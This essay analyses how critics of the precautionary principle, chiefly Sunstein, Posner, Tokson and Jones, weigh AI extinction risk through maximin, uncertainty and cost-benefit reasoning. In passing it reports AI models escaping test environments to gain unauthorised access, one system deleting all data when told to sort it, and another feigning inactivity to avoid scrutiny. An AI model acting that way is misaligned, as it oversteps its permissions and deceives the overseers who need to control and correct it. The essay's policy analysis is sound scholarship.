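# How critics of the precautionary principle have classified AI extinction risk since 2023

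## The case against the precautionary principle and the exception its critics keep

The precautionary principle is the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before the harm is proven. It developed in environmental and health policy. Its supporters cite cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that the material made people ill, and a great many people breathed it in before the proof came. Many economists, legal scholars and advocates of free innovation reject the principle. Some prefer cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's expected gains and losses, usually in money, to decide whether to adopt it. Others favor permissionless innovation, under which people may by default develop new technology without prior approval and society deals with any harms afterwards.

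Most of these critics, however, still accept precaution against catastrophic or irreversible harms. This is the catastrophe exception. Since 2023, its defenders have had to decide whether it covers AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, including by escaping human control. The risk is inside a critic's exception if that critic's own rule, as he or she applies it, calls for precaution against it, and outside if it does not. Few critics use these terms. Some have never said outright whether the exception covers the risk, so their position is inferred from what they wrote about related questions.

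### A weak principle and a strong one

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed to in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 was the first to codify precaution globally, according to the Global Development Research Center's *The Rio Declaration*. Its wording is modest because it rules out only one reason for delay, and governments can still cite others.

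The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in full in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises a threat of harm to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also requires whoever proposes the activity to prove that it is harmless. The core sentence does not require the harm to be serious or the measure to be worth its cost. This omission was at least partly deliberate. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove the damage later.

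### Two objections and a dying lake

Critics mostly attack the strong version of the principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Laws of Fear* (2005) is the standard critique, takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation carries possible risks too, so the principle rules out both regulating and not regulating, which leaves anyone who follows it with no permitted option.

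The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake is dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the chemical will save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die either way. All agree that the chemical will do some harm to the land animals that drink there. The precautionary principle therefore rules out both adding the chemical, which would harm the animals, and withholding it, which could let the lake die.

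The second objection is that precaution ignores forgone benefits. In the lake example, if the first group of scientists is right, refusing the chemical means losing the lake, but that loss is easy to overlook because nobody did anything to cause it. With AI, the forgone benefits could be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei wrote this while arguing for a slowdown, which makes it a fair statement of what a slowdown might forgo.

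In defense of the principle, the economist Alan Randall points out that Sunstein's paralysis argument works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most formulations mention severe harm, and in many historical cases the two risks were far from equal. This reply seems right about the Rio wording, but it is much weaker for the Wingspread wording, which sets no threshold of severity.

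Sunstein has a different objection to the weak version, which he considers trivial because nobody demands absolute proof before acting. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites many cases in which people used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that even a weak principle affects the choice of method, since it counts against any decision procedure that would lead to inaction merely because no probabilities are available. Cost-benefit analysis can be such a procedure because it needs probabilities.

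### Why the critics stop at catastrophe

Most critics accept something like Randall's point about unequal risks. The case for letting people innovate first and fix problems later depends on someone being around to fix them. Courts can award damages after a chemical spill, and a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but extinction cannot be corrected afterwards. Sunstein therefore accepts protective measures against catastrophe as reasonable, under certain conditions. The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer applies the exception for catastrophic risks to autonomous weapons but not to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks).

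*Catastrophe* (2004), by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, was an early attempt to apply cost-benefit analysis to extinction. Posner thought the precautionary principle too vague to replace a comparison of costs and benefits, but he argued that governments were neglecting dangers such as asteroid strikes, bioterrorism and physics experiments gone wrong. He also discussed superintelligent machines, two decades before most other critics of the principle did.

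Posner uses ordinary expected value, multiplying a loss by its probability and comparing the result with the cost of prevention. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he regarded as conservative. If the chance of extinction is one in ten million per year, the expected loss is $60 million per year, and a precaution that removed the whole danger for less than that would be worthwhile. He applies no special rule to catastrophes, so extinction is an exception, if it is one at all, only because the loss is so large.

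The weak point is that nobody knows the probability of most of these dangers. Posner's partial remedy was to work backwards from what a government spends to the probability that spending implies. If a government regards $6 million a year as enough to deal with a $600 trillion danger, it is acting as if the annual chance were about one in 100 million. One can then ask the relevant scientists whether they believe that figure. This can show that spending is absurdly low without anyone having to name the true probability.

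Four conditions recur across the exceptions: how bad and irreversible the harm is, how credible it is, what the precaution costs, and whether the precaution can work. The philosopher David Resnik includes nearly all of these in his own version of the principle, which calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on its effectiveness and cost. Resnik distinguishes plausible from probable. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously, such as precedent, analogy or explanatory power, so a person can consider a threat plausible while thinking it will almost certainly never happen.

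Extinction more or less satisfies the first condition, so most of the disagreement about AI concerns the other three. Credibility is the most difficult of these. Risk managers commonly accept that the worse a harm is, the less likely it needs to be to justify prevention. Some defenders of precaution go further and argue that the probability of a huge harm hardly matters, provided the harm is scientifically plausible. For a critic, the danger is that anyone with a plausible story about extinction could then stop anything, which would revive the self-defeat objection.

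### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and maximin

How strict a critic can make the credibility condition depends on whether anyone can assign probabilities to the danger. Decision theorists speak of risk when a person knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the possible outcomes are known but nobody can assign them probabilities. Posner's calculation is suited to risk. For Knightian uncertainty, many writers on precaution have turned to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

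Hansson's lake will do for this too. Score the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the land animals as −5.

| | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17, and Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. Probabilities can change the answer. Adding the chemical always lowers the payoff by 5 and raises it by 12 only if the first group of scientists is right, so it has the better expected value once the chance that they are right exceeds 5/12, or about 42%. Minimax regret, a rival rule for uncertainty, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best available one. Doing nothing could fall short by 7 and adding the chemical by only 5,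 so this rule favours adding it. Its supporters like it because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, which maximin leaves out. Neither rule needs probabilities, yet they recommend opposite choices here, so calling a situation uncertain doesn't settle whether to be cautious.

Maximin can also give silly results. Given one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, therefore restricts the rule to cases where knowledge of the likelihoods is missing or very insecure, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes that are realistic, and the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.

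Gardiner had climate change in mind, among other things. For AI, the hardest requirement to meet is the last one, that people care little about gains above the minimum. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases cares a great deal about those gains, and can reject maximin on Gardiner's own terms without denying that extinction is possible.

### From the pause letter to the calls for a slowdown

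Until 2023 few critics of precaution had needed to apply these arguments to AI. On 22 March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so critics could no longer dismiss the risk as something only people outside the industry believed in.

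In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and keep the means to shut a model down, and they would have faced legal action over critical harms such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July. The number later reached 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate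 slowdown, which they believe the world lacks, but they did not ask for a halt. In terms of the four conditions, they were conceding that the precaution could not yet work and asking for help to make it workable.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, also resigned over similar worries, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

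Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%. At 10%, Posner's calculation gives an expected loss of $60 trillion, enough to justify almost any precaution that works. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, with no record of past extinctions to base it on. A critic who refuses to treat it as a probability again faces Knightian uncertainty, where the choice of decision rule determines the answer.

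Others denied that the threat was credible. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argued that an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did not, people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. The first claim assumes that good values come with intelligence, which is much of what the two camps disagree about. Franzen worries more about people using AI against one another.

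Amodei's call to slow down appeared on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with it the same day, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. His objection concerns the harm the precaution itself would do. The harm for which Amodei gave a timeframe is also well short of extinction. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI grew more powerful without guardrails.

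He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had "made little sense" at the time. Models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. By 2026 he believed researchers could use the time well, and that a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the danger. He therefore changed his mind in large part because of the fourth condition, whether the precaution can work. A critic could have rejected the pause letter and accepted the 2026 plan on the same principles.

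Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with proposed principles for legislation. He objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. This is hard to reconcile with Posner's calculation if one treats the probability as fixed. On Amodei's view, precautions are supposed to change the probability, so an estimate of the danger means little until someone says which precautions it assumes.

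## Cass Sunstein: protective measures are reasonable, on conditions

Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor behind the paralysis argument, has also spent two decades working out when precaution makes sense. AI extinction risk falls within his exception, though placing it there takes a small inference. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he lists artificial intelligence among the problems that can make strong protective measures reasonable, and he mentions extinction by name. But he doesn't assert that AI meets his conditions. He notes that some people think it creates an uncertain risk of catastrophe, and asks how society should respond if they are right.

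### Two narrower principles

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". He proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2005).

The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies to harms that nobody can undo and whose size and likelihood regulators don't know. Under it, regulators should give something up now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. The idea comes from finance, where people pay for the right to decide on a trade later because they expect to know more by then. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, which was in effect asking it to buy an option of this kind.

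The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst cases. Sunstein gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the size of the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and regulators sometimes face Knightian uncertainty. The first two are failures to do cost-benefit analysis properly. Sunstein kept returning to the third, where nobody can do that analysis in the usual way.

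His main example in those years was climate change. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he wrote that if aggressive measures against global warming are justified, one reason is that the risks may be catastrophic and scientists cannot assign probabilities to the worst cases. The 2024 paper contains nearly the same sentence, with artificial intelligence in place of global warming. He thus added AI to his exception as another example of an argument he had already made, which may be why he says so little about AI itself in the paper.

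In between, Sunstein (2020) was harsher about the maximin rule. In *Maximin*, he called it in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", because it is likely to make people worse off. He found it attractive in four circumstances. In two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis also gives a cautious answer, because the worst case is either very bad and fairly likely, or so bad that the expected loss is large even at a tiny probability. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Even then, he worried that caution might forfeit what he calls miracles, meaning extraordinarily high payoffs whose probability is low or unknown. In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, he again insisted that Knightian uncertainty is real.

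### What to do when nobody knows the odds

Sunstein begins the 2024 paper by separating pure uncertainty from what he calls bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies within some range. A range of 1.99% to 2% is almost ordinary risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure uncertainty. He sets aside ignorance, where people cannot even describe the bad outcomes. AI arguably involves some ignorance, since it may cause harms that nobody has imagined, but extinction is easy enough to describe, however it might come about.

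Sunstein rejects several ways of handling unknown probabilities. John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about the same problem as Knight, listed the tricks people use to act as if they knew the odds. They assume that the future will resemble the past, trust that current prices already reflect what is coming, or copy what everyone else believes. Keynes thought these tricks ridiculous. Sunstein gives an AI version of the first, the argument that AI won't produce horrific harm because earlier technologies didn't. He also rejects the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all outcomes as equally likely when nobody knows better, because having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely.

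Sunstein argues that a regulator who is considering waiting for more information needs that same information to weigh the costs of delay. Waiting can help, because time and research can turn uncertainty into risk. The US Office of Management and Budget used to advise agencies to consider putting off a decision while they gathered data, though the same guidance warned that delay has costs.

Breakeven analysis works better, up to a point. The regulator asks whether a measure would be worthwhile even at the unfavorable end of the range. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Its net benefit is at least $50 million, so the regulator doesn't need a more precise estimate. In another of Sunstein's examples, a technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a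 mistake, because even the lowest estimate of the benefits exceeds the costs.

Both examples work because the two ranges don't overlap. Sunstein then imagines a technology whose costs run from zero to $900 billion, or to something far worse, such as human extinction, while its benefits run from zero to $900 billion or perhaps $2 trillion. If nobody can assign probabilities to these outcomes, breakeven analysis doesn't help. AI looks roughly like this to someone who takes both the hopes and the fears about it seriously.

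### The conditions that Rawls and Gardiner attached

That leaves maximin, which Sunstein illustrates with Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would take the second. But the first might look better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the second gamble almost always ended in the slap.

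In his theory of justice, John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about further gains, and faces alternatives too terrible to accept. He thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree. Gardiner later borrowed these conditions.

Gardiner applied the conditions to environmental policy and argued that climate change meets them because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. Sunstein sees a puzzle in Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic, since anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it a probability of sorts. This matters for AI, where much of the argument is about whether extinction is realistic. A skeptic who rules out extinction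 as unrealistic is estimating its probability, and has to justify that estimate as much as someone who puts it at 10%.

Gardiner also thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. He takes this as a warning about how the general idea is applied, but keeps the idea itself. That is fair up to a point, but the rule supported caution in two cases where caution now looks mistaken, which gives critics some reason to doubt it in the next case.

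### Four objections, and how well he answers them

One objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay, and Rawls's condition that they care little for gains seems to limit maximin to bargains like this. Sunstein replies that real policy disputes are almost never so easy, which is closer to conceding the objection than rebutting it. Following maximin on climate change would probably mean much higher energy prices and more unemployment and poverty. Defending maximin in such cases requires dropping the condition about gains, and Sunstein thinks it far from obvious that one should.

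Economists made a different complaint against Rawls, that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. In one example, the first option offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, while the second offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. A follower of maximin takes the second, which is absurd. Sunstein answers that the example assumes probabilities, which don't exist under pure uncertainty. Someone who avoids an unknown chance of disaster might still accept a known chance of one in a million. The objection is strong again when uncertainty is confined to a low range. If people know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still require them to give up almost anything to eliminate it.

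Milton Friedman denied that there is any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty. He argued that people's choices reveal the probabilities they implicitly assign, so they can be treated as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities, but argues that they don't show that anyone knows the actual odds. His two Labradors also reveal subjective probabilities when they make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, without knowing the odds. He also imagines an urn of 250 balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. An observer can't learn how many balls are blue from whether someone agrees to draw.

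Sunstein then asks whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no past frequencies to draw on, and he doubts that Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, have any better basis for an answer. A Bayesian would probably reply that regulators have to decide anyway and might as well state the belief they are acting on. Sunstein follows Elster in arguing that one can always get a number from somebody, but that doesn't make it rational to act on it. This seems right about the number, but regulators still need some way to decide.

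Sunstein considers the last objection, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, the most forceful, and he mostly agrees with it. Regulators have long records on food safety, workplace accidents and air pollution, and even for pandemics and climate change they may be able to give a range of probabilities, such as 2% to 30%. His only reply is that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

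He does not name them, and whether AI is one is open to argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. If the probability were known to fall within the range of these estimates, maximin would be unnecessary, because Posner's arithmetic already justifies very expensive precautions at 10%. But skeptics put the chance close to zero, and neither group has a record of past cases to support its estimate. The full range of informed opinion is wide enough to place AI near the pure-uncertainty end of Sunstein's scale.

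### How much worse, and at what price

Despite these objections, maximin still applies in some cases. To decide when, Sunstein asks how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people would give up by avoiding it. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions even when they have no confidence in any probability estimate.

Sunstein compares two options, one with a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, the other with a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, one chooses the first, giving up a possible extra 5 to avoid a possible extra loss of 1. This is silly if the numbers are dollars, but much less so if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. One therefore has to know at least roughly how far apart the outcomes are, not just how they rank.

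Simple arithmetic, which Sunstein doesn't do, shows how much the choice depends on these distances. The table gives the probability of the worst case at which the two options have the same expected value, assuming the worst case is equally likely under either. At higher probabilities, the cautious option is better.

| Cautious option (best / worst) | Bold option (best / worst) | Probability at which they are equal |
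|---|---|---|
| 10 / −5 | 15 / −6 | 83% |
| 10 / −5 | 15 / −1,000 | 0.5% |
| 10 / −5 | 1,010 / −1,000 | 50% |

Under maximin, one chooses the cautious option in every row. This is hard to defend in the first row, where caution is the better choice only if the worst case is very likely. It is easy to defend in the second, where the bold option is better only if one is more than 99.5% sure of avoiding disaster. The third row adds one of Sunstein's miracles, which makes the case for caution much weaker even though the disaster is as bad as before. Optimists about AI believe the third row describes the actual choice, while people who think no benefit could come close to matching the harm of extinction believe the second row does.

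In a regulatory example, Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion in net benefits a year or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. He suggests that maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome, may be the sensible rule here because the potential loss is too small to worry about.

Sunstein also imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, with no known probabilities, and as many others that are merely very bad but have known probabilities of up to 90%. It can remove any of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it starts with the possible catastrophes, and paying to remove even one might leave no money for the hazards that are almost sure to happen. This is a good objection to applying maximin to every imaginable catastrophe, but it has less force against someone who would apply it to only two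 or three dangers, including AI.

Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health, safety and more. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable where genuine catastrophe is possible, the probabilities are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI alongside pandemics and climate change. He writes that such measures will help people sleep at night, and he accepts that they may turn out to be excessive ("so be it").

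This last remark is surprisingly relaxed, given that Sunstein has just spent several pages on the downsides of precaution. Many people would mind if the excess precautions delayed a cure for cancer. Sunstein seems aware that the argument is unfinished, since he calls his concluding paragraphs a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Would precaution against AI cost little?

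Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when following it does not mean very large losses. Whether AI meets this condition depends heavily on the precaution. A permanent ban on advanced AI does not meet it, unless one thinks the promised gains are mostly hype. The safety plans and shutdown controls in SB 1047 would have meant very small losses compared with what AI might bring.

A pause of a year or two is somewhere in between, because it postpones most of the gains without destroying them. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI might go wrong, first lists some possible benefits, including a shorter working week, universal basic income and less time in front of screens. Most people could wait two years for these. Medicine is different, because a patient who dies during the pause never gets the cure. That loss might come to a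 great many lives, but it is still much smaller than the loss from never developing the technology.

So some precautions meet the condition or come close, but maximin does not support the cheapest of them. The rule compares worst outcomes without regard to their likelihood. If extinction remains possible after a developer writes a safety plan, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the plan, so the rule, taken literally, favors saving the cost of the plan. Only a measure that removed the possibility of extinction would improve the worst case, and such a measure would probably have to be drastic enough to forgo the extraordinary gains.

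People can often judge that one policy makes a disaster less likely than another without knowing how likely it is under either. For example, a model that its developers can switch off is presumably less dangerous than one they can't. Such a comparison is enough to justify a precaution with small downsides. It fits the rough weighing of gains and losses that Sunstein recommends, but it isn't maximin. His conclusion that strong measures are reasonable is more convincing than the rule he uses to approach it.

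He also warns that precautions can create uncertain risks. For example, a slowdown in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, and nobody has good probabilities for that either. Anyone who applies maximin to AI must also consider the worst case of the precaution, which brings back some of the paralysis that Sunstein criticized in the strong precautionary principle.

### Matthew Tokson's firmer conclusion

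Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, has fewer doubts. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to a maximin strategy, and prefers meaningful regulation now to laissez-faire or a wait-and-see approach. Writing shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called the bill a small step in the right direction. He describes maximin as justifying a regulation that reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. Strictly speaking, though, maximin favors the option with the least bad worst outcome, and the rule does not support SB 1047 because extinction would have remained possible under the bill.

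He is responding to an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write as *AI Snake Oil*. According to Tokson, they begin from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They hold that extinction by AI is so unlike any earlier event that history can't be used to estimate its probability, and conclude that such estimates should not guide policy. The argument has some force, because a government that may restrict research on the basis of expert estimates with no method behind them can restrict almost anything.

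Tokson replies that the principle about reasonable people would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have already acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures, and he thinks only "the most radical libertarian" would insist on waiting for them. This is slightly unfair to his opponents. Even in his own summary, they object that the estimates have no basis at all, which is a much more serious fault than imprecision.

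Tokson's better reply is that the estimates have a basis. He divides extinction by AI into three steps: someone builds AI more capable than people, it fails to share human goals, and people die out as a result. Each step has precedents. When he wrote, AI already beat people at chess, Go and many standardized tests. One system, told to sort data quickly, deleted it all, and another pretended to be inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Humans, the most capable species, have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of the three steps gives an estimate of the extinction risk.

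The multiplication is valid as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, for example, give 10%, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the most anyone can defend is a probability between 10% and 90% for each step, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. This is bounded uncertainty, but the bounds are very wide, so Tokson has shown that people can reason about the risk without showing that they can say how large it is.

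The steps are also unequally supported. Evidence for the first two has grown since 2024, most obviously when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. The third relies on a comparison between AI and a dominant species. Even if one accepts the comparison, a faster extinction rate does not establish how likely any particular species is to die out. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet.

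Tokson also cites a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He admits that this is a best guess, but says that regulators should listen when the people who know a technology best are alarmed by it. Keynes described this technique of falling back on the judgment of the majority. Sunstein agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody has a sound estimate of the probability, and with Tokson that regulation can be reasonable without one.

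Tokson's two arguments are also in some tension. Maximin is meant for cases where the risk can't be estimated, so the better the estimate, the less reason there is to use it. Perhaps he needs only one of the arguments to succeed. If the chance really is around 10%, expected value supports strong measures, and if nobody knows the chance, something like maximin might. But he also concedes that regulation could be wrong if the uncertain benefits it impedes outweigh the uncertain harms. Sunstein hesitates for this reason, and Tokson doesn't discuss it further.

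In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes, more practically, that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would help answer Sunstein's question about how bad the worst cases are. The exercise suits disasters that insurers and their customers would survive, so regulators would learn more from it about a huge cyberattack than about extinction.

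### What Sunstein has added since 2024

Much of Sunstein's work on AI in 2025 was about its uses. In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) examines how well AI can predict and why it sometimes can't. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, a related working paper describes a contest in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of data to predict what would happen to particular families. The models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein concludes that outcomes in complex systems, whose parts influence one another, often resist prediction, and that for some outcomes even a range of probabilities will never narrow much. He doesn't apply this to extinction, but it supports his doubts about putting a number on AI catastrophe. If nobody can forecast one family's next year from rich data, it is hard to see how anyone could forecast what several competing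 companies and governments will do with superintelligence.

In September 2026 he became more definite about policy. Three days after Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic, Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the United States needs an AI regulatory commission "now". He would let it investigate companies, demand regular disclosures and impose civil penalties. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, and generally to consider costs and benefits when making ordinary rules. It could issue emergency rules and orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably subject to judicial review.

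This arrangement resembles his theory, with cost-benefit analysis for most purposes and something faster for catastrophe. His exception is unchanged, but in 2024 he had said only that strong measures could be reasonable, and now he wanted an agency with the power to impose them. He left open whether the agency should license AI, the question that matters most to supporters of permissionless innovation, and he called all his design notes tentative. He justified the agency by citing current risks and growing public concern, and did not mention extinction.

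Six days later, in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) took up the objection that American regulation is pointless unless China regulates too. He answered that much regulation prevents harm at home. Nobody says that the United States should have no Clean Air Act until China passes one, and the same is true of laws against fraud or rules on cybersecurity. He supports the commission as long as it protects against serious domestic risks, does not stifle desirable innovation and does not endanger US interests. A rule against AI cyberattacks, for instance, might do harm if it also held back AI that defends against them.

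The argument works for fraud but much less well for extinction, because a system built in China could kill Americans whatever American law required. A reader, Matt Reardon, made a similar point in the comments. He wrote that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect against existential risks, and that those rules affect the work on which companies and countries are competing. Unilateral rules would still reduce the danger from American systems, which matters a lot while American companies are ahead. Sunstein agrees that an agreement with China is important, but he does not say what the United States should do about catastrophic risk if it can't get one.

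## Charles Jones and other economists: extinction risk weighed like any other cost

Sunstein turned to maximin because he doubted that anyone could put a probability on extinction by AI. Several economists use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They either assume a probability or work out how high it could be before AI stopped being worth having. They don't need a special rule for catastrophes, because the same analysis that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution can justify very expensive precautions against extinction if the loss is big enough.

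These economists are not declared opponents of the precautionary principle. Charles Jones of Stanford, whose calculations are the best known, argues neither for nor against it in his two papers on AI. His work is relevant because he applies the critics' preferred method to extinction. The method usually justifies large precautions, so one can infer that these economists would include the risk in any exception they made, though they have no reason to make one. But on some assumptions, the same method justifies accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

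### How much growth is worth a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the normal American growth rate, and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long society should let it run.

To compare economic growth with the risk of death, Jones needs a dollar value for life. People pay for small cuts in their risk of dying, for example by choosing a more expensive but safer car. Economists scale these sums up to one death avoided and call the result the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million, which is roughly the figure US agencies use. Jones divides this by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left and gets $250,000 per year of life. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year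 of life is worth about six years' consumption.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the chance of extinction times this value of life. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% growth from AI. As people get richer, extra money benefits them less, and they would give up more of it to stay alive. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss also reaches 10%, and society should stop.

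When that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra money falls. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Growing 55-fold takes 40 years at 10% a year, and the chance of surviving 40 years with a 1% annual risk of extinction is about 67%. So a society with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in order to be 55 times richer if it survives.

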